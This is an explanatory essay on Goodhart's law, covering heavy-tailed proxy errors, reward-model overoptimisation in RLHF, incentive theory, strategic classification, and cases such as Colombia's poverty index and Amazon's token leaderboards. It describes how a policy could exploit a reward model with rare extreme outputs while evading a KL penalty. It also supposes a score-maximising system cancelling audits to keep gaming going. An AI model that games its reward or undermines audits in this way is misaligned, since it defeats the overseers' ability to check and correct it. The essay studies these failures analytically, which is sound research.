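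If the errors are exponential, selecting for higher scores eventually stops raising expected welfare. Exponential errors are memoryless, meaning that errors above any threshold exceed it by the same average amount. Once the cut-off is so high that every option needs some error to pass, the good and bad options that pass exceed it by the same amount on average. Among these options, a higher score gives no further information about welfare, and the correlation between the two is exactly zero.

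With power-law errors, average welfare peaks at about 0.925 when the system keeps the top 7 per cent. As the system keeps fewer options, average welfare falls back towards 0.5, the level expected from choosing at random. During this fall, score and welfare are negatively correlated among the options kept. Options with lower welfare need larger errors to pass the cut-off, and the average amount by which a power-law error exceeds the minimum needed grows in proportion to that minimum. The worse options that pass therefore tend to have higher scores. For example, if the cut-off is 3, an option with welfare 1 needs an error of at least 2, and such options have an average score of about 4.3 if they pass. An option with welfare 0 needs an error of at least 3, and the average score of those that pass is 5.

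### Why a heavy tail fills the top with errors

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, explains the contrast by comparing the ways a very high total can arise. Suppose goal and error follow the same distribution and add up to 8. Under the standard normal curve, 4 from each is about 8,000 times as likely as 7 from one and 1 from the other, because extreme values are so rare. With densities that fall as x^−3.5, 7 and 1 is about 18 times as likely as 4 and 4. In that case, a very high score comes almost entirely from the goal or almost entirely from the error, and the two are equally likely.

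The highest scores mostly reflect the goal if its tail is heavier than the error's, and almost always reflect error if the error's tail is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a version of this for goals and errors that both follow power laws. When the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers approaches 1. When the error's tail is heavier, the correlation eventually turns negative, but this can require very strong selection. In one of their examples, with a very accurate score, harm begins only when the system selects about one option in four million.

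Research on human performance has reached similar conclusions. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that as selection continues, the average skill of the survivors can first rise and then fall, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

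*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that if the error is independent of the goal, selecting high scores never does worse on average than choosing at random. Independent heavy-tailed errors can erase all the gains from mild selection, as in the last column of the table, but they can't push average welfare below 0.5. Selection can leave people worse off than no selection only if the errors are linked to welfare.

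### A rule for how hard to select

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn their results into a rule of thumb. If ρ is the correlation between score and goal in the whole population, a system should not keep a share smaller than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

The right-hand side is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. For ρ = 0.9 it is about 48 per cent (El-Mhamdi and Hoang print 49), so a system should do little more than discard the lower half. For ρ = 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, far higher than one could expect from a score for human welfare.

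The rule is meant for errors with thick tails, especially power laws. For normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a much looser condition, α > exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the same ratio of standard deviations. Under this condition, a system can keep as few as the top 12 per cent of options at ρ = 0.9, and about one in 50 billion at ρ = 0.99. Even with stricter selection, the score becomes less informative but not harmful. The rule is also too strict when the goal itself follows a power law, as the example of one in four million shows.

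The rule is only approximate even where it applies. In the power-law column of the table, it would stop selection at the top 35 per cent, where average welfare is 0.82. Selecting only the top 7 per cent would have raised the average to 0.925, and selection could have continued to nearly the top 1 per cent before the average fell below 0.82. The rule is cautious in this example, but someone who didn't know the error distribution could not have known that the extra selection was safe.

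### When errors depend on welfare

A more serious problem is the assumption that the score's error is independent of welfare. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* found this implausible because the usual worry is extremal failure. For example, smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with more imitation humans than real ones. Leaving attributes out of the score also makes the error depend on welfare. In the town with four attributes, the score minus welfare equals minus the sum of care and health, so the error grows as care and health fall.

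Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. They distinguish four outcomes, according to what happens as the cut-off on M rises towards its limit:

- No Goodhart effect: M and G stay positively correlated among the options kept, and the average of G approaches its highest possible value.
- Benign: the correlation goes to zero, but the average of G still approaches its highest possible value.
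- Weak: the average of G stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the average of G approaches its lowest possible value.

In the table, the normal errors are benign and the exponential errors are weak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call the power-law errors strong, because they use "strong" for a negative correlation. Under the later definitions, the power-law errors are weak, because average welfare falls back to 0.5 rather than to 0.

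Majka and El-Mhamdi first assume that goal and error are jointly normal, with any correlation between them. If the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is always benign, and dependence only changes how much the goal gains. For example, if the goal has a standard deviation of 1 and the error 0.5, raising an already high cut-off by one point raises the average goal by about 0.8 when the two are independent, 0.73 when their correlation is 0.4, and 0.94 when it is −0.4. A negative correlation helps because an option then needs a higher goal value to make up for its negative error.

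Their second case, the strong one, is much worse. The goal averages 1 and can't fall below 0, the error has a power-law tail, and large errors occur mainly where the goal is close to 0. Among options scoring above a high cut-off m, the average goal is roughly (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. If η is 1 and the cut-off is 10, the average goal is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. A lighter tail makes the outcome worse here, unlike with independent errors. This is because only options with an even smaller goal are then likely to have errors large enough to pass the cut-off.

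However, the reversal depends on comparing the two errors at the same cut-off. In this model, the share of options above a high cut-off is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so the average goal among the top α is roughly α for any b. A system that keeps the top 1 per cent gets an average goal of about 0.01 with either error. For a fixed degree of selection, the weight of the tail therefore hardly matters, and the damage comes from the link between large errors and low welfare.

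El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed an extreme case of such a link. In their example, the score's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but the tail is heavier where the goal is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal among those selected falls without limit. Checking the score's average accuracy in every group of residents would not detect the problem, because the groups differ only in how often extreme errors occur.

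### Staying close to a baseline

If the trouble comes from extreme options, one remedy is to penalise a system for moving far from its usual behaviour. Developers of language models do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They start with a base model and train a separate reward model to predict how people would rate its answers. They then train the language model to maximise

E[U(π)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

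Here π is the new model's policy (the probability that it gives each answer), π₀ is the base model's policy, and U is the reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail when the error in the reward has a heavy tail. There are then policies that get arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model, but are no more useful than it.

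When rewards have a heavy tail, a model can raise its average reward while staying close to the base model by giving extreme answers very rarely. Suppose the chance that the base model's answer gets a reward above t is t^−2.5. A new model gives answers with rewards above 1,000 in 1 per cent of cases and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by more than 10, and its KL divergence from the base model is about 0.12 nats. If it instead gives answers with rewards above a million in one case out of 100,000, its average reward rises just as much and the divergence falls to about 0.0002 nats. With a light tail, where the chance of a reward above t is e^−t, the divergence would be about 10 nats in either case. A ministry that let an AI system make only small changes to its decisions on average would face the same difficulty, because the system could leave 99,999 decisions out of 100,000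 alone and record an absurdly large contribution in the remaining one.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but training may not produce them. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which could still produce useful behaviour. They are more pessimistic about systems with a fixed limit on divergence, where making the rare exploits more extreme may raise the reward more than improving ordinary answers would. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, loosening the penalty increases the model's usefulness without limit.

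They also tested two open-source reward models on random text and on ordinary answers from a chat model. The rewards mostly looked roughly normally distributed, although one test was ambiguous. A deliberate search for text with very high rewards found little to exploit. A policy that produced the best text from this search 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the base model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

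Other researchers have nevertheless measured overoptimisation in language models trained against reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the errors depend on the goal, since answers that exploit an error in the reward may also tend to be bad answers. They give an example in which selection fails even though the errors have light tails. The goal follows a normal curve, and the errors are also normal but occur only when the goal is within one standard deviation of its average. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling options with large errors, so stricter selection eventually stops improving the goal.

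Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it can introduce another error. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to take huge gains or losses into account.

### What anyone can know in advance

The view is useful in practice only if designers can learn the distribution of the errors before they optimise. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that designers can't, because nobody can write the true goal of a general-purpose AI system as a formula and so nobody can calculate the discrepancy or its tail. Training adds further discrepancies, because a model learns from limited data and never reaches the exact optimum of its objective. They conclude that the strong case is a plausible default, that the breaking point can't be located beforehand, and that developers should therefore limit optimisation on principle, by stopping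 training early or restricting what a model can represent.

Maier and colleagues go too far when they say that avoiding the strong case requires the discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the goal. In the table, normal errors have a thicker tail than welfare, which can't exceed 1, yet the average welfare of the selected options approaches 1. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also looked light-tailed. Uncertainty about the tail is a reason for caution, but not evidence that the tail is heavy.

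Their point about knowledge is stronger. In the power-law example, average welfare has fallen to 0.68 by the time a system selects one option in a thousand. A pilot study of 200 options would have about an 82 per cent chance of including none that scored so highly, while a system that searched a million options would find about a thousand of them. The evaluators would also need to know the true welfare of each option in the pilot, because they can find the error only by comparing the score with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open the problem of how to estimate tails. They add that the available sample of errors is often biased, and that someone must also work out whether the errors depend on the goal.

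The evidence on contribution is worrying because it suggests that contribution may have a heavy tail. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 0.5 per cent account for more than two-thirds of total market value. This would be good news if the goal were economic output, because extreme scores could reflect extreme achievements. But welfare probably varies much less. If contribution has a heavy tail and welfare doesn't, the difference between them must have a heavy tail too, even when every contribution is recorded correctly.

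A system may also create errors that no earlier sample could contain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a simulated recommender that shows a user one item in each of 100 rounds. Each item is a number, and the user is more satisfied the closer it is to what they currently want. What they want depends partly on a fixed preference and partly on what the recommender has already shown them. After each item, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the recommender adjusts by an amount that depends on its step size.

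The score and the goal use the same formula for satisfaction and the same fixed preference. The only error in the score is an underestimate of how much past content changes what the user wants. El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 step sizes and found a correlation of 0.8 between score and goal. The highest goal value at any step size was 56,539. The step size with the highest score, 61,099, had a goal value of 986, less than 2 per cent of that maximum.

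El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence that the same thing happens in practice, and their formula for satisfaction gives another reason for doubt. An item that exactly matches what the user wants adds 100,000 to the total, while one that misses by 0.1 adds about 100. The formula therefore builds in extreme values, and a few near-perfect matches can determine which step size performs best. The simulation shows that a small mistake about how people respond can ruin a score that correlates well with the goal, but it doesn't establish that feedback between a system and its users is enough to produce heavy tails.

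## The view that scores fail because people respond to them

The simulated recommender failed because its score was wrong about how users would react to what it showed them. Economists who study pay and regulation treat such reactions as the main problem. Once a score affects someone's money or prospects, it is an incentive, even if nobody intended it to be. People learn what raises the score and do more of it, and welfare falls if the score rewards the wrong things. Campbell's law predicts much the same, but the economic models also calculate how strong an incentive should be. They also suggest that the failure can be fixed, because whoever set the reward can change it.

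The usual model has a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. The principal can't observe the agent's effort and can only pay according to a measure of performance. In the early models the agent had a single task, and the main drawback of performance pay was that it exposed the agent to bad luck. Those models couldn't explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist.

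### Work that nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models an agent who has several tasks. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Critics said that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills tested, and that a fixed salary would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom found conditions under which the critics are right.

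In Holmström and Milgrom's model, all tasks draw on the same supply of attention, and people will do a certain amount of work without any reward for it. They apply it to a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without some of that care. The best contract then pays a fixed fee with no bonus for speed, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

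Suppose the contractor will happily work eight hours a day, and the value of the work is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. Under a fixed fee, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will agree to four of each, which is worth 16. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, the contractor earns more for every hour moved from care to speed, and so moves all of them. The value then drops to zero, however small the bonus is and however many extra hours the contractor works because of it.

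The drop is so abrupt because the contractor finds an hour of one task exactly as tiring as an hour of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases. Ignoring risk, the best reward for a unit of measured effort is

b = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more measured effort, and B₂ that of a little more unmeasured effort. The fraction, which comes from the agent's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If an hour of test drill displaces half an hour of other teaching and the two are equally valuable, the reward should be half the value of the drill. If the other teaching is three times as valuable, the reward should be −0.5 times the value of the drill, so the best policy is to penalise good test results. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, the fraction is negative and the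 reward should exceed the value of the drill.

Employers have other remedies besides changing the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another job with a fixed wage. Employers can also restrict workers' outside activities, or change who owns the assets workers use. Hamburger chains, for example, took at most 10 per cent of sales from their franchisees, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the restaurant and so has a reason to look after it. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström described his career as a move from narrow models of performance pay towards this wider set of instruments.

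Splitting jobs works less well for a score that covers a person's whole life, because residents can't delegate activities like sleep the way a firm can give sales to one employee and maintenance to another.

### A measure that pays for gaming

A score can also reward things that have no value. George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) models measures that misstate the value of effort, so that workers misdirect their effort and employers do better with weaker incentives. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a performance measure by how much it distorts effort and how much risk it carries. Gibbons's *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001) sets out a simple version in which the same actions determine both a person's real contribution and the measure, but with different weights.

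For example, suppose a resident can put effort into output, care and gaming. Each unit of effort on output adds 1 to the value the resident produces for others and 1 to the resident's score. A unit on care adds 1 to the value only, and a unit on gaming adds 2 to the score only. A city pays a reward of b for each point, and effort on each activity costs the resident half its square. The resident adds effort to each activity until the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which gives b units on output, none on care and 2b on gaming. The value produced is b and the effort costs 2.5b², so the net value is b − 2.5b².

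| Reward per point (b) | Output | Gaming | Score | Value | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Net value is highest at b = 0.2 and negative above 0.4. But the score rises in proportion to b, and four-fifths of it comes from gaming whatever the value of b. A city that judged its reward by the scores would therefore always want a bigger reward.

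With one unit each of output and care and no gaming, the resident would produce a value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a net value of 1. Even the best reward achieves only a tenth of that. Budde's *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (2006) derives a formula for this share. When the activities don't affect each other's costs, the share is the squared cosine of the angle between the vector of values (1, 1, 0) and the vector of score weights (1, 0, 2), which is 0.1 here. Blocking the gaming without counting care would raise it to 0.5, so improving the measure helps far more than adjusting the reward.

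Budde adds that the angle is a reliable guide only if the activities are independent. In one of his examples, only the first of two tasks has value, but the measure counts both equally. The share is a half if the tasks are independent, and three-quarters if doing either makes the other easier. So the same score can be a better incentive for one population than for another.

The table doesn't show who bears the loss. If the city pays the rewards from its own funds, residents earn 5b² and lose 2.5b² through effort, so they gain overall and the city loses. But many scores are used to allocate a fixed supply of jobs, loans or school places. If every resident games equally, their chances stay the same, and as a group they bear the whole burden of the effort.

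Gibbons, following Baker, also argues that a measure can correlate closely with the goal and still be a bad incentive. A division's earnings and its company's share price both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may be highly correlated. But a manager paid according to the division's earnings will neglect investments that pay off later. The correlation describes how the two moved under the old incentives, but whether earnings are a good incentive depends on which actions they encourage once pay is tied to them.

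Evidence from firms fits the theory, both where incentive pay failed and where it worked. Sears paid mechanics in its American car-repair shops according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary ones. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. When a company that installed car windscreens switched from salaries to piece rates, output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new pay attracted and kept more productive workers. Gibbons treats this as an exception consistent with the theory, since few jobs are so narrow and easy to monitor. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) finds from managers' contracts that car dealerships appear to base the main bonus on the best measure available, judged by its risk, distortion and openness to manipulation. Dealers can choose well because they know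 roughly what they want from a manager, but it is harder to say that a government knows what it wants for its citizens.

### Raising the bar, and who pays for it

Computer scientists have studied a related problem, in which people alter their data to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant, who stands for everyone being judged, then changes their data whenever the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of the change. The Jury wants its decisions to match what people were like before the changes, so it has to account for those changes when it chooses the rule.

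Suppose a city wants to give a benefit to residents whose honest score is at least 50. The benefit is worth 1 to every resident, and each point they add to their score takes away 0.1 of that value, so they will add up to 10 points to qualify. If the city sets the cut-off at 50, everyone with an honest score of 40 or more will qualify. If it raises the cut-off to 60, only residents with an honest score of 50 or more will.

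But everyone who then pays for extra points had qualified honestly. A resident with an honest score of 50 has to spend the entire value of the benefit to get it, while one with a score of 45 gives up and spends nothing. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) define the social burden as the average cost that qualified people must pay to be accepted. They prove that this burden rises when an institution makes its rule more accurate by accounting for gaming. If the qualified residents' honest scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100, a fifth of them start below the new cut-off and need 5 more points on average. The burden rises from 0 to a tenth of the benefit's value.

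The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to change their data. If a second group has to pay 0.2 a point, perhaps because its members can't afford an adviser or a day off work, its burden is 0.2. That figure assumes they all pay, but they will buy at most 5 points, so those with honest scores between 50 and 55 lose a benefit they deserve. Milli and colleagues illustrate the disparity with credit scores of Black and white Americans.

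Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, analyse what happens when one rule has to cover both groups. In the example, the right cut-off is 60 for the first group and 55 for the second. A compromise of 57 admits members of the first group with honest scores as low as 47 and excludes members of the second with honest scores of 51. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their model, a single rule makes both kinds of error when one group finds it harder to raise its scores. They also construct cases in which subsidising the second group makes the institution's decisions more accurate but leaves both groups worse off.

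A score that is hard to game can be accurate and still do harm. In these models, altering the data never improves anyone, so all the effort spent on it is wasted. The case for a tougher rule depends on whether the institution's use of the extra accuracy does enough good to outweigh the burden on the people being scored.

The best rule can also be very hard to find. Hardt and colleagues show that even getting close to it is NP-hard for general patterns of gaming costs, including when the Jury knows exactly who is qualified. Any method that always succeeds would become impractically slow as the population grows, unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result, under a similar assumption, to finding a rule that only needs to be better than slight variations on it. Both results concern the worst possible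 populations. Gaming costs in a real population may have a simpler pattern, as they do in the city with its single cut-off.

### Scores that change the people they describe

A scorer might skip the calculation and keep updating the rule as people react. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that change the outcomes they predict. They call a rule performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable rule if people's reactions are mild enough compared with how sharply the scorer's losses curve.

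For example, suppose residents of a town report 10 hours of volunteering a month on average, and the city publishes that average as the expected standard. For each hour in the standard, residents report half an hour more than they otherwise would. The average rises to 15, so the city publishes 15, and the next average is 17.5. The average settles at 20, where the standard correctly predicts what residents report. If residents added more than an hour for each hour in the standard, the average would keep rising forever.

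A stable rule can still have a bad outcome. At 20 hours the city's prediction is accurate, but the extra 10 hours might be real help, invented help or time taken from sleep. Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish stable rules from optimal ones, since a scorer that anticipated people's reactions could sometimes find a rule with smaller losses than retraining would.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a score can encourage people to improve. In their model, people divide a fixed amount of effort among activities, some worthwhile and some not, and the scorer sees only the results. Suppose a student has one unit of effort. Spending it on study adds 1 to both the exam mark and the homework mark, while spending it on cheating in the exam or copying homework adds 1.5 to that mark only. If only the exam counts, the student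 will cheat. If both marks count equally, study earns 2 points and either kind of cheating earns 1.5, so the student will study.

Now suppose each kind of cheating adds 3. The student can split their effort equally between the two and gain 1.5 on both marks, which is more than studying adds to either. No choice of weights can then make studying worthwhile, nor can any other rule that never penalises higher marks. In general, a score can encourage a mix of activities only if people can't get the same results with less effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that whenever some rule of this kind encourages the right mix, a weighted sum can too.

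This supports the economists' claim that failure can come from bad design, because changing the weights is enough to fix the problem with the first student. But the designer has to know how effective each form of cheating is. The second student's teachers would need a better exam, because no change to the weights would fix the current one.

### Colombia's poverty index

In the early 1990s, Colombia's government began using a composite score to decide who should receive social benefits. The SISBEN, or Census of the Poor, scored families from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor), using about 24 questions on housing, utilities, education, income and household make-up. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but municipalities ran the interviews and entered the answers.

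*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. At first, many residents thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews jumped around mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many families scored just below the cutoff of 47 and far fewer scored just above it. This difference grew over the following years.

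Camacho and Conover looked for innocent explanations for the cliff. They applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers didn't determine anybody's benefits, and found no cliff. Officials also didn't seem to be moving to poorer districts over time. But the researchers found about 415,000 people in families whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, and all of them scored 31.

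When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores. People had changed the scores mainly by changing the answers, so an auditor who only checked the arithmetic would have found little wrong. The cliff was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, but only in interviews from the six months before an election. There was weaker evidence that it was smaller in areas with more newspaper readers or many community organisations. This pattern suggests that politicians were lowering scores to win votes, although families and interviewers may have cheated as well.

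By a rough calculation, about three million people had their scores changed, a third of the number who should have qualified. This cost about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover leave open whether welfare fell. The money could have helped the poorest people instead if the formula identified them correctly, but the officials may have done some good by lowering the scores of people in need whom it wrongly excluded.

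Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new scoring formula secret. Secrecy makes it harder to aim at a cut-off, but Camacho and Conover cite later work that found individuals manipulating the second census too. Secrecy also prevents honest people from checking whether their score is right.

### Pricing manipulation in Kenya

A more ambitious remedy is to publish the formula but design it on the assumption that people will react to it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this in Kenya, where lenders already used mobile-phone data to decide who could borrow. About 1,500 participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers offered them payments to change particular habits, such as how often they called or texted, and varied the offers at random. They used the responses to estimate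 how hard each habit was to change.

The researchers then built formulas that used phone behaviour to guess facts about people, such as their income, and paid participants if a formula put them in the desired category. Some formulas came from ordinary machine learning, which chooses the weights that predict best on old data. Others were also designed around how people would respond to the weights, so they relied less on habits that were easy to change. Only some participants learned the formula, and when they did, the second kind predicted better than the ordinary kind.

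This is good evidence that a designer can reduce the damage from gaming without secrecy. However, the researchers had to run an experiment on the population to find out how hard gaming was, and they used small payments over short periods. A lifelong contribution score that affected housing and work would give people much stronger reasons to look for new tricks, and more time to teach them to each other. The researchers also judged formulas by how well they predicted, and didn't measure whether participants were better off.

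### Ranking staff by the AI they use

Amazon set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking their token use on internal leaderboards. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. By May, the Financial Times had reported that some employees were raising their totals with unnecessary work, a practice they called tokenmaxxing.

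Two articles relay the report: The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* and Maruccia's *Amazon employees are inflating AI usage to top leaderboards and impress managers*. The employees used MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating AI agents that can sort email, post messages and release code.

Amazon said that token use would not count in performance reviews. Employees told the Financial Times that managers were looking at the figures anyway, and one said the tracking created "perverse incentives". In the earlier table's terms, the official reward per point was zero, but people acted on the reward they expected. A designer can't remove an incentive just by announcing that a number doesn't matter, especially while it stays on a leaderboard.

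The gaming may have done harm beyond wasting computing. Clubic's *Amazon fixe des objectifs d'usage de l'IA* points out that MeshClaw can act on live systems, so an agent run started only for the leaderboard may still release real code. Amazon later restricted access to the team statistics. In October 2026 it revised its guidance for engineers, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that it now tells them to recognise when AI doesn't help. According to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026), Amazon wants them to judge AI by its effect on customers and the business, and warns that usage targets can drive up costs.

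The evidence is thin. The original report relied on three Amazon employees, and nobody has published a count of the wasted tokens or measured the effect on anyone's work. The Decoder mentions similar behaviour at Meta but gives no figures. The case also concerns people gaming a single measure, not an AI system maximising a composite score. The AI agents were only tools that employees used to raise their own numbers.

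### Where better incentives stop helping

The Colombian and Amazon cases support the claim that people respond quickly to what a score rewards, and the Kenyan experiment supports the claim that design can help. But every remedy depends on a good model of the response, and a modest error in that model can turn an expected gain into a loss. Suppose the city in the earlier table believes that a unit of gaming adds 1 point to the score, when it really adds 2. The city will calculate that the best reward is 0.5 and expect a net value of 0.25. The actual net value will be −0.125, so residents and the city together would have been better off with no reward. The city's estimate could also be right at first and become wrong when somebody finds an easier way to game the score.

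People may respond to a score in ways that a model leaves out. Some schools and surgeons, for example, refuse to serve people who would lower their scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent redistributes effort and the Contestant alters data, but neither can turn people away.

A more basic limit of this view is that people's responses to the score may not cause the harm. In the town with four attributes, the system itself changed how residents spent their time.

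The analogy between the system and an agent like Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor is useful but incomplete. The homeowner can weaken the contractor's incentives by paying a fixed fee, because the contractor will do some sensible work without a bonus and doesn't mind dividing it as the homeowner wishes. A system built only to maximise a score has no such willingness. To weaken its incentive, its designers would have to limit how hard it optimises or give it some other goal, and the theory of pay doesn't cover how to do either.

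The system may also have a reason to allow gaming. Suppose the city in the earlier table keeps its reward at 0.2, and free audits would make gaming worthless. The audits would stop residents from gaming and raise net value from 0.1 to 0.18, but they would also lower the average score from 1 to 0.2. A system that controlled the audits and maximised the average score would cancel them, even if it had never altered a record and no resident had asked it to cancel them.

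## The view that a contribution score does not measure welfare

Some critics think it is a mistake to use a record of what people give as a proxy for how well they live, even before anyone optimises the score. They would object even if a city's audits worked, its residents were honest, and the system that uses their contribution scores never pushed anyone into ninety-hour weeks.

### Testing what a score measures

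*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) introduces computer scientists to tests that social scientists have long had for this kind of mistake. Institutions often care about constructs, abstract ideas that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a person's socio-economic status. They have to infer a construct from things they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions. For example, an institution that uses income to measure socio-economic status will rate a wealthy artist with a small income too low.

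A reliable measure gives similar results when the thing it measures stays the same. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, was scored on changes in his pupils' test results and got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely improve that much in a year, so the score probably reflected something other than his teaching.

Construct validity is the extent to which a number measures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. The last column of the table shows how each aspect applies to a hypothetical contribution score that a city uses to measure welfare.

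| Aspect | Question | Evidence against the contribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Happy, healthy pensioners score close to zero |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | It counts working hours but not pain or friendship |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same thing? | It disagrees with good surveys of how people live |
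| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up a different construct? | It mostly shows who has a job |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't include? | High scorers are no healthier than low scorers |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already know about the construct? | Scores rise when grieving people work longer |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Low scorers lose services they need |

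Computer scientists usually check instead whether a model predicts new data well. A model that predicted next year's contribution scores perfectly could still fail every test in the table.

An invalid measure can hurt people even if nobody games it or optimises it hard. Universal Credit, a British benefit, depends on a claimant's monthly income, which the system calculated from the wages paid in a one-month period. Human Rights Watch found that someone who earned £1,000 a month and received it on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose money they needed.

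### Three gaps between contribution and welfare

A contribution score measures what other people get from a person, while welfare is how well that person's own life goes. A system that maximises output will keep people healthy only as far as health makes them productive. Suppose a clinic can afford one operation. It could end a retired man's severe hip pain for the last ten years of his life, or fix a driver's mild knee trouble, which makes her miss three days of work a year. The system will choose the driver, because relieving the retired man's pain produces no output. If she then stops missing work but still can't walk far at weekends, the system will not treat her again, because that would not raise her output.

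Even a complete total of contributions would leave out what people lose by giving. A defender might answer that it would include all the good people do for each other, because whatever one person gives, somebody else receives. But if a woman gives up sleep to nurse her father, and this adds 5 points to his welfare and takes 7 from hers, total contribution rises by 5 while total welfare falls by 2.

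A second gap is that most scores rely on existing records, which cover paid work but usually omit care at home. Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of national output, has the same gap. If two neighbours each look after their own mother, their work adds nothing to GDP. If each pays the other to do it instead, GDP rises by two wages, although the mothers get no more care. A city could narrow this gap by asking carers to keep diaries, which would make its contribution score fairer but still not a measure of welfare. The woman who nurses her father would get credit for her work, but her score would rise as she gave up sleep to care for him.

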